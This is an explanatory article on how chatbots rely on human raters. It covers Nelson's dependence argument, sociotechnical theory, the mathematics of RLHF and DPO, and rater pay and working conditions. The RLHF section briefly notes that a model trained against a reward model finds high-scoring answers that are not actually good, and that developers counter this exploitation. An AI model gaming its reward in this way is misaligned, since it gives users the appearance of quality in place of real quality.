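# How chatbots depend on human feedback, and what that means for their reliability

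## The claim that chatbots depend on people

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, and the company that builds it adjusts the model's behaviour using people's judgements of its answers, a process called training on human feedback. Paid raters compare and score answers, company staff write the raters' instructions, and users can mark a reply as good or bad. People disagree about how much a chatbot depends on these raters, staff and users, and whether its answers deserve trust as a result.

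A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer ends. The function contains adjustable values, often many billions of them, and training changes these values.

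Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the public internet. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal values to make the piece that actually came next more probable. In this way the model learns grammar, a range of styles and a great many facts, along with plenty of the mistakes people have written down. A model fresh from pretraining does not yet work as an assistant, because it responds to a question by continuing the text in some plausible way. The continuation might be an answer, or it might be more questions, as on an exam paper.

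Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and then on feedback, so that it becomes more likely to produce the sort of answer that raters preferred. Human feedback is one of several signals at this stage, since developers also use scores from other models and automatic tests. Both stages adjust the same model, but pretraining pushes it towards the text that came next in the collection, while training on human feedback pushes it towards answers that somebody thought were good.

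### Nelson's argument

In *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, Nelson (2023) argued that language models are "completely dependent on human knowledge and labor". John P. Nelson, then a postdoctoral fellow in the ethics of AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the essay to counter press coverage that treated large language models as early signs of an AI that will supersede humanity. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published it first, and Scientific American reprinted it in August 2023. Nelson's argument contains five claims.

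1. Frequency in text cannot tell a model what is true. Nelson asks the reader to imagine a model whose whole training collection is seven sentences about bears. Four are sensible and all different (bears have claws, bears sometimes eat fish). The other three are one sentence repeated: "Bears are secretly robots." The numbers are easy to work out. "Are" follows "Bears" in four sentences out of seven, and "secretly" comes next in three of those four, so a model that simply matched the frequencies would write the robot sentence three times in seven and each of the others one time in seven. Real collections have the same trouble on a larger scale, because people write conflicting things about quantum physics, Joe Biden and healthy eating. Nelson exempts no data set from this, including academic literature.

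2. Feedback supplies the evaluation that the text lacks. On Nelson's account ChatGPT cannot compare or assess information by itself. It can only produce text like the text people wrote when they were comparing and assessing, and it favours text resembling the answers that people have already marked as good. The marking comes from users, from the development team and from contractors. (Nelson mentions in passing the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing material for very low pay.)

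3. Good answers on a topic require feedback on that topic. It doesn't help, he argues, that good information about the topic is all over the internet, or that a book has an excellent Wikipedia page. "The model needs feedback, not just content."

4. Fabricated answers show where feedback was lacking. Nelson tried this out by asking ChatGPT for the plots of fictional works, having found that it did worse on fiction than on nonfiction, which he put down to less rigorous training. It summarised *The Lord of the Rings* with only a few mistakes. For Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Pirates of Penzance* and Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, both well known if less famous, it produced something close to a word game in which the right names of characters and places fill the slots of a wrong story.

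5. The human labour will always be necessary, at least if a model is to go on improving or to cover more subjects. When developers add new sources to the training collection, the model needs further training on whether and how to build sentences from them. And when the accepted view on a question changes, Nelson expects extensive retraining. His examples are whether salt is bad for the heart and whether early breast cancer screening is useful.

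Someone could agree that counting sentences is no guide to the truth about bears, and that raters' judgements help, but still doubt that every topic needs its own judgements. The question is whether judgements on one topic improve answers on another, for example whether rewarding a careful answer about tax law also makes the model more careful about operettas. The claim about plots is relevant here because Nelson takes the bad summaries as a sign that judgements on other topics had not carried over to plots. The word "always" makes the last claim a prediction about every future way of building a model, which goes well beyond describing ChatGPT in 2023.

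### Three kinds of dependence

"Human knowledge and labor" covers three different things, and Nelson moves between them freely.

A language model depends on human writing for its pretraining, and most of the people who produced that writing did not write it for a model. Nelson means these people when he tells the user to thank the thousands or millions of hidden people "who wrote the words it crunched". The bear example is also about them, since it shows what a model inherits from writing alone.

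Chatbots also depend on human judgements of answers. People make these judgements deliberately, about particular outputs, and mostly because a company has asked or paid them to. The claims about feedback, topics and fabricated plots all concern such judgements, and would make no sense if chatbots needed only people's writing.

Finally, chatbots depend on people to keep renewing both. The world changes, new sources appear and experts revise their advice, so a model that was right about salt can become wrong even if the model stays the same.

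A chatbot can depend on people in some of these ways and not in others. A model straight out of pretraining depends on human writing but not on raters. If a company stopped collecting ratings on the day it released a chatbot, the model would go on producing answers as before, losing accuracy only as the facts changed. A company that replaced every rater with an automatic test would still be using a model built from human writing. So a finding that developers need fewer raters does not show that they need less text, and neither finding would show that they can stop updating the model.

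Nelson also mentions the people who program the models and who build, maintain and power the hardware. Their work is essential, but every large piece of software needs such people, and it does not determine which of two answers about salt the model is more likely to give.

### Sociotechnical systems

Social scientists call this kind of arrangement a sociotechnical system, in which machines, people and organisations produce the results together, so no single part explains them. The term is much older than chatbots, and the idea comes from British coal mining.

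In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for working practices that might raise productivity without much new capital. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that output in the newly nationalised mines was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that the men on one seam had organised themselves into small groups that ran their own work, swapping roles and shifts with little supervision. Absence was low and productivity high on that seam, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the usual problems.

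Eric Trist and Bamforth published their study of mining in 1951. Its subject was the change from "hand-got" mining, in which a small team did every task at a short coalface, to the mechanised "longwall", which strung the men out along one long face and divided the work between shifts, so that nobody saw the whole job. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast's guide to the article, lists the consequences that Trist and Bamforth described, among them broken social bonds, quarrels over blame and extra layers of management. Until then engineers had designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to call for. Trist proposed instead to treat the people and the equipment as two factors, with economic performance and job satisfaction depending on how well they fitted each other. (He credits the reframing to a paper of his own from 1950. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in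 *Socio Technical Approach*, trace the approach to the 1951 study.)

*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, reports a later Tavistock project that measured the difference organisation can make. It compares two longwalls in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the divided longwall, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the shared one, 41 men shared all the tasks and one pay note. The cutters on the divided longwall were paid by the yard, so they did not much care if they left coal for the next group to dig out, and a quarter of all the time at that face went on work that one group had made for another. The divided longwall reached 78 percent of its estimated potential output, after an allowance for its poorer haulage, while the shared one reached 95 percent. Absence took 20 percent of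 shifts on the divided longwall and 8.2 percent on the shared one. Cutting technology cannot explain these differences, since it was the same on both. But the study covers only one pair of workplaces, and the researchers claim to have established the direction of the difference, not its size.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, applied the idea to machine learning. They argued that research on fair algorithms drew the boundary of the system too tightly, around the model and its inputs and outputs. Their main example is a risk assessment tool for bail decisions, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit if courts use certain thresholds. But judges make the actual decisions. Some defer to the score, some ignore it, and some depart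 from it in biased ways, so the guarantee can fail even when the tool works as it did in testing.

The mistake in the bail case is what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. They describe four more:

- the portability trap, which is to reuse in one social setting a solution that designers made for another;
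- the formalism trap, which is to suppose that a mathematical definition captures the full meaning of a contested idea like fairness;
- the ripple effect trap, which is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already in the system;
- the solutionism trap, which is to forget that the best solution may involve no technology.

They argue that a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element already gives better results and keeps the problem manageable, without requiring designers to model all of society.

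Dhole (2023), in *Large Language Models as SocioTechnical Systems*, applied all five traps to language models, reasoning that they affect society in radically different ways from other machine learning and need separate attention. One aim was to distinguish the responsibilities of the technical parties from those of the social ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the models "inherently sociotechnical" because humans train them on data that humans created, and then use them in ways that affect many others. In the bail example, the judge decides what to do with the model's output. A chatbot's users do the same, but raters and the staff who instruct them also make decisions that shape the model before any user sees it.

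### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a model gives correct answers, and flags those that may be wrong, across topics, users and time. A high average score is not enough. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. The first makes its ten errors across many subjects and attaches a warning to most of them. The second makes all ten on drug doses and states them as confidently as its other answers. A nurse could work with the first but not the second, even though they are equally accurate.

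Consistency across users means that a person whose question contains a mistaken assumption should get the same facts as a person who asks neutrally. Consistency over time means that an answer should not become wrong without warning when medical advice changes. Nelson's plot summaries are a failure of consistency across topics, since ChatGPT did much better on one book than on the other works. They are also a failure to signal uncertainty if ChatGPT presented the invented plots with the confidence that he describes as typical of fabricated answers.

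Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, and it is less obvious that reliability belongs to a whole system of people and machines. Anyone can measure a model's own accuracy by asking it a hundred factual questions and counting the right answers, with no rater or manager involved. But the count is not enough to explain why the model does well on some subjects and badly on others, or to predict whether it would do as well next year. If Nelson is right, both depend largely on the people who judged its answers and on whether anyone keeps paying them to do it.

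## How ratings change a model's behaviour

OpenAI published the standard method for training a chatbot on people's judgements in March 2022, in a paper about InstructGPT, a group of models built from its earlier language model GPT-3. ChatGPT followed later that year, and its announcement described the same method with slight differences in data collection, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In this method, raters first write good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They then compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

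### Demonstrations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations, which are answers of the kind the model should give, and the training set covered 12,725 prompts. Contractors made up 11,295 of these prompts themselves, because few people were sending plain instructions to GPT-3 at the time, and the other 1,430 came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. The total overstates how much the contractors wrote, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different sample answers to it. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on the contractors' own prompts and 88 on the customers'.

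Imitation works like pretraining, with the rater's answer as the text to predict. Developers usually don't train the model to predict the prompt, so that it learns to answer questions rather than ask them.

Lambert shows how much post-training as a whole changes a model's answers. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

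Demonstrations push the model towards one particular answer and never show it a bad one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to get people to judge which of two answers is better than to get experts to write demonstrations.

### Comparisons and the reward model

For the comparisons, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, most of them from customers, with four to nine answers each. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the raters produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

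Other developers have collected less detail from raters, or discarded some of what they collected. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of the method, in which raters only picked the best of four answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked raters how strongly they preferred an answer. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, notes that in its 2022 work Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. A reward model trained this way learns only which answer the rater chose. If one rater chose an answer for its accuracy and another for its politeness, the data would record both choices in the same way.

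To make a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which assigns a probability to every token, with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) after finding that training could be unstable at 175 billion.

The numbers need some relation to the raters' choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

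P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises that to 73 percent, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95 percent. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it at the average score of the raters' own demonstrations.

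Suppose that raters compare A and B four times and A wins three. The formula gives A a probability of 3/4 when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and a reward model that fits these comparisons should arrive at that gap. Training gets it there by minimising a quantity called the loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. A reward model that scored A and B equally would have a loss of 0.69 every time. With a gap of ln 3 the loss is 0.29 on each comparison that A won and 1.39 on the one it lost. That averages 0.56, and no other gap does better. (If A had won all four, there would be no best gap, because a larger one would always fit better.)

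### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

OpenAI's reinforcement learning used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers and none labelled by humans. The software draws a prompt, the model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in OpenAI's case) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to read these answers, and the raters influence this step only through the reward model.

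A reward model makes mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which is the model as it stood after imitating the demonstrations. Training maximises

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

where both averages run over the answers that the model now gives. Mathematicians call the second average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is a number that the developers choose. A large β holds the model close to its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

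The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each answer's value by the total over all possible answers gives probabilities that add up to one.

In this example, answers A and B from before are the only possible answers, and the model started out giving A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. If B's score is 0, A's is ln 3. With β at 0.5, exp(ln 3 / 0.5) is 3 squared, or 9. A's weight is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and B's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model should now give A 1.8 / 2.6 of the time, or about 69 percent.

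Training stops at 69 percent, even though A is the better answer, because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 69 percent, the average reward is 0.76 and the penalty is 0.28, which leaves 0.48. If the model always gave A, the average reward would be 1.10, but the penalty would be 0.5 × ln(1 / 0.2), or 0.80, which leaves 0.29. Staying at 20 percent would leave 0.22.

The result depends heavily on β. If the same raters still preferred A three times out of four, the model would give A 43 percent of the time with β set to 1, and 95 percent of the time with β set to 0.25. So the staff member who sets β can affect how often a user sees A as much as the raters do.

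The effect of training also depends on how likely the model was to give an answer beforehand. In this example, training multiplies the odds of A against B by nine, but a model that originally gave A once in a million times would still hardly ever give it. Moderate training on feedback therefore mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already write. Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the general idea that post-training draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He expects the theory to hold for light post-training but not for the much heavier kind that the leading models now get.

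Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real chatbot, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Reinforcement learning instead moves towards the optimum by trying a sample of answers and adjusting the model a little each time. OpenAI found that this step made its models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but that it could undo most of the damage by mixing in more training on pretraining text.

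The steps can repeat. Raters compare answers from the newly trained model, developers update the reward model, and reinforcement learning starts again. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best solution and solves it for the reward. The reward of an answer turns out to equal β × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared term cancels:

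P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [ln(new_A / old_A) − ln(new_B / old_B)]))

The language model's own probabilities replace the scores, so developers can train the model on the comparisons directly. Each update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The example gives the same result. A rose from 20 to 69 percent, a factor of 3.46, and B fell from 80 to 31 percent, a factor of 0.385. The first factor is nine times the second, and 0.5 × ln 9 is ln 3, so A's chance of winning is again three in four.

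In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. Developers of open models began using it in late 2023. One drawback is that DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new answers as the model changes. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has generally prevailed despite being harder to run, though he admits that its advantage is hard to quantify. Some developers use both. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that alternating between the two improved the match with human preferences and made it harder for the model to exploit the reward model. DPO doesn't reduce the raters' work, because it needs the same comparisons as RLHF with PPO.

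### What InstructGPT achieved

OpenAI found that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 first got well-chosen examples of how to respond. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

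The judges were the same contractors who had produced the training data, so they may have preferred InstructGPT because its answers were fitted to their own taste. OpenAI therefore tested a separate group who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. But this group came from the same two vendors, so the result is little evidence of what other kinds of people would prefer.

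The answers raters preferred were not always more accurate. Most of the InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model that raters had preferred in OpenAI's headline result. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### How judgements reach answers that nobody has rated

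Raters see a tiny part of what a chatbot will ever write, and training can start from very little human feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which used such feedback to teach software to play Atari games, estimates that 5,000 judgements take roughly five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Raters' judgements also affect how a reward model scores answers they never saw. The reward model is a language model with a changed last layer, so it already represents a great deal about what a text says and how it says it. Training on comparisons links these features to the raters' choices. If raters keep choosing answers that stick to the requested format, the reward model will give higher scores to other answers that do so, even on subjects no rater has looked at. Because it combines evidence from many comparisons in this way, it can learn from pairs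 that raters compared only once.

The influence of the judgements then spreads a second time during reinforcement learning. An update that makes a good answer to one prompt more likely changes internal numerical values that the model also uses for other prompts, so it can alter answers to questions not asked in training.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new raters. They divided their contract raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. The drop was small, and both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, about 73 percent.

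The evidence on new subjects is more informal. Over 96 percent of OpenAI's prompts were in English, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This counts against the strictest reading of Nelson's claim that a model needs feedback on each topic. But it was the tendency to follow instructions that carried over. A model can learn that from comparisons about cover letters and Facebook advertisements, but it still can't give the plot of *The Pirates of Penzance* unless it learned the plot from some text.

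Raters' mistakes spread in the same way as their good judgements. If raters tend to choose longer answers for no good reason, the reward model will score longer answers higher on every subject, and reinforcement learning will make the chatbot wordier.

### Where human comparisons sit in recent models

By 2026 developers had added many more training stages. The chipmaker Nvidia documents the post-training data for its Nemotron models in unusual detail, and most of the data come from other models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote all 3.7 million worked answers in mathematics, not counting proofs. For ordinary conversation, Nvidia took opening prompts from public collections of chats, had the model GLM-5 write several replies, and used a reward model to choose the best. For InstructGPT, people had written the demonstrations and made the choices. Nvidia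 next trained Ultra with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, many with automatic checks, and then used more than ten specialised "teacher" models to score its answers.

Human comparisons enter this process mainly through reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the family, says its reward model learned from votes on LMArena (a website where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots), some machine-made safety examples, and a published dataset called HelpSteer3. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 comparisons, each scored from −3 to 3. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same three sources, so one batch of human judgements has helped to train several models.

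In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is the last of three reinforcement learning stages, after one with automatic checks and one on software engineering. Nvidia added it to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Cohere also used RLHF in the final phase of training Command A, which it calls polishing. The newest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), lists no separate RLHF stage in its outline of post-training. Nvidia trained Super by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, after which it trained specialised teachers and merged their skills into a single model. It trained the smaller Lightning model only by imitation and reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

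The 40,000 human comparisons are few beside the millions of machine-written answers, but the number of examples is a poor measure of influence, because a reward model trained on those comparisons can judge any number of answers. The order of the training stages is a better guide. It suggests that in these models human comparisons mainly affect tone, helpfulness and the handling of instructions, while skill in mathematics and coding owes more to other models and to automatic checks. Lambert divides post-training in a similar way. He also points out that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so ChatGPT and Claude may rely on human comparisons more or less than Nemotron does.

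Some developers now run RLHF without collecting new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes its RLHF prompts from an old set of comparisons without using the raters' choices, and gets every score from a public reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. But people helped select the comparisons used to train that family, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes their work as the most effective part of preparing the data.

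## Who the raters are and how their work is organised

Most raters don't work for the company whose chatbot they help to train. OpenAI hired its InstructGPT raters through outside firms, and on larger projects there may be two or three firms between the developer and the rater. Each firm controls and sees only part of the work, which makes bad ratings harder to notice.

### From the AI company to the rater

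Google's supply chain is among the best documented. Google gets raters from GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of them itself and takes others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. So a person can spend every working day on Google's products while holding a contract with a staffing firm such as Digitive. One Digitive worker complained of having no holiday pay, sick time or paid days off, unlike GlobalLogic's own employees.

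The AI company decides what the ratings are for and which vendor gets the contract. It doesn't have to know how the vendor treats people. Contractors on Google's AI products say that more than 200 of them lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Particle News, summarising Wired's reporting, says Google replied that the contractors worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for their conditions. But competition for Google's business still affects raters. Another Digitive worker recalled the man in charge of Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet secured the project.

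The vendor recruits the raters, measures their speed and accuracy, and can suspend them. It also knows far more about them than they know about its clients. Workers are suing Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, accusing it of collecting and exposing their personal data, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Yet CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that job postings typically don't name the AI developer and that people who take the jobs must sign non-disclosure agreements. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a freelance writer who had done rating work for several vendors recalls never knowing which company's product it was for.

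Workers who have questions must send them back up the same chain. In March 2022 a worker in Kenya who was labelling text for OpenAI came to an explicit story in which the victim's lack of consent was clear at the start but later became ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for Time, Perrigo (2023) found no reply in the document that recorded her question.

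### The work and the pay

That worker helped filter harmful text for Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, and about three dozen people in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before it reached users. The labellers are the Kenyan workers Nelson mentions, though labelling text for a filter is a different job from comparing a chatbot's answers.

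Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Three said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the requirement was 70. At 250, workers would have a little over two minutes for each passage, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. All four described lasting mental harm and said counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health care to Sama.

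The second kind of work is comparing and correcting answers. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the vendor Telus, described ranking results from two versions of the search algorithm, shown side by side, by how well they met the user's needs. GlobalLogic has long supplied "generalist raters" for search. In 2023 it added "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The super raters, who include writers and teachers, review, edit and rewrite answers from the Gemini chatbot.

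Developers also want difficult tasks from professional fields, with expert criteria for judging the answers. Mercor has advertised for a psychiatry expert to design clinical scenarios and check a model's output against evidence-based standards. Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter, told CBS News that she spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write fiction and drama, which she compared to working with a student.

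Mercor also hires non-experts. In late 2025 it abruptly ended Musen, a Meta project in which contractors analysed video, after telling several of them that it would run until the end of the year. More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and Mercor offered contractors a new project paying $5 an hour less, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Mercor called some of the details inaccurate without saying which, and stressed that its work is temporary. One contractor, in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, called the ending more sudden than any they had seen on other AI projects.

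The sources give these hourly rates:

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling harmful text at Sama in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax (Sama's figure: $1.46 to $3.74) | Perrigo |
| Rating search results at Telus in Missouri, 2025 | $14 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Rating for Google through a staffing firm, 2025 | $18 to $22 | Particle News |
| Rating for Google as a direct GlobalLogic hire, 2025 | $28 to $32 | Particle News |
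| Analysing video for Meta through Mercor, 2025 | $21, then $16 on the new project | Briefly |
| Checking AI search output as a Mercor "generalist" | $50 | CBS News |
| Writing and judging psychiatric cases for Mercor | up to $350 | CBS News |

The lowest Kenyan rate was below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. Mercor, by its own figures, pays an average of $105 an hour for AI training jobs. That average is a poor guide to typical pay if a few specialists earn several hundred dollars an hour and thousands of others earn $16. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even professionals earning $150 an hour or more as just as expendable as anyone else.

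### Waiting, timers and unclear standards

The most detailed evidence on American raters comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most commonly Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance.

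The hourly wage leaves out much of the time the work takes. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 percent spent more than eight, and only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours a week unpaid would earn $11.76 an hour, below Missouri's minimum wage of $13.75 at the time. More than half also said they took unpaid qualification tests. Pulitzer Center reporters followed the platform Mindrift, which pays for each accurately completed task, through its 2025 job postings. Many of its workers said they had gone weeks or months without being offered a task.

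Speed is the other constant complaint. Sixty-nine percent of the survey's respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14 percent found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. One former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform was suspended for three months and got what looked like an automated reply when they asked for an explanation. A manager eventually restored the account.

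AWU-CWA and TechEquity are campaigning for these workers, and some of their headline figures need careful reading. They report that 87 percent of respondents "regularly" get tasks they lack training for, but this includes people who said it happened about once a month. Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more. They also report that 86 percent of respondents worry about money, but their breakdown of 63 percent who worry often and 26 percent who worry sometimes adds up to 89 percent.

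The sampling is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and nobody knows how many satisfied raters never saw it. There is also no list of raters to draw a random sample from. The researchers estimate the workforce at "likely tens of thousands", but they found no public data that would settle its size. So the survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and tight timers exist at several large vendors, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are in the industry.

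Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing work make a better sample harder to get. In February 2025 a complaint accused GlobalLogic of illegally silencing raters about pay. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, told Fortune (2025) that the company had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. At least two of the contractors dismissed that summer have complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for such disputes, that they lost their jobs for organising or speaking up. GlobalLogic has not answered these allegations publicly in any detail, but a rater who has heard of them may well decide not to fill in a questionnaire.

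### Hidden labour and obedience

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave this kind of job its best-known name in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They studied people in India and the United States who did small paid tasks behind services that looked automatic. A client's software sends out a task and gets back an answer, and the client never has to deal with the person who supplied it. Gray and Suri argued that automation keeps creating such jobs, because each advance makes possible a new, harder service that needs people until software catches up. They also argued that workers take on burdens an employer would normally bear, such as the time spent finding the next task. The unpaid waiting in the American survey fits that argument well.

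*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, examines how such conditions affect the data. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of ideas, practices and objects that sustains a form of power.) Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, reading clients' instructions and interviewing workers, managers and clients. They found that clients write their own view of the world into the instructions. Workers can choose only from the client's categories in the interface, and the performance measures reward following them. A worker who thinks a category is wrong can say so, but giving the expected answer is safer for someone who badly needs the income. The client may then wrongly assume that the worker agrees with the categories.

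Some of the American testimony suggests the same thing. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer with none had marked their work down, and that managers then advised doing more tasks to raise the average rather than appealing. But the Sama worker who was unsure about consent did query the category, despite earning about $2 an hour or less. Depending on the work makes it riskier to ask questions, but the design of the channel for asking them probably matters as well.

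Many raters also like the work. Despite their complaints, respondents to the same survey valued working from home and setting their own hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. A third reported a disability. One contractor had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job and moved to online work because each bout left worse symptoms. When managers at Sama ended the OpenAI project early to protect staff from disturbing text, workers objected that it was how they provided for their families. Most moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs.

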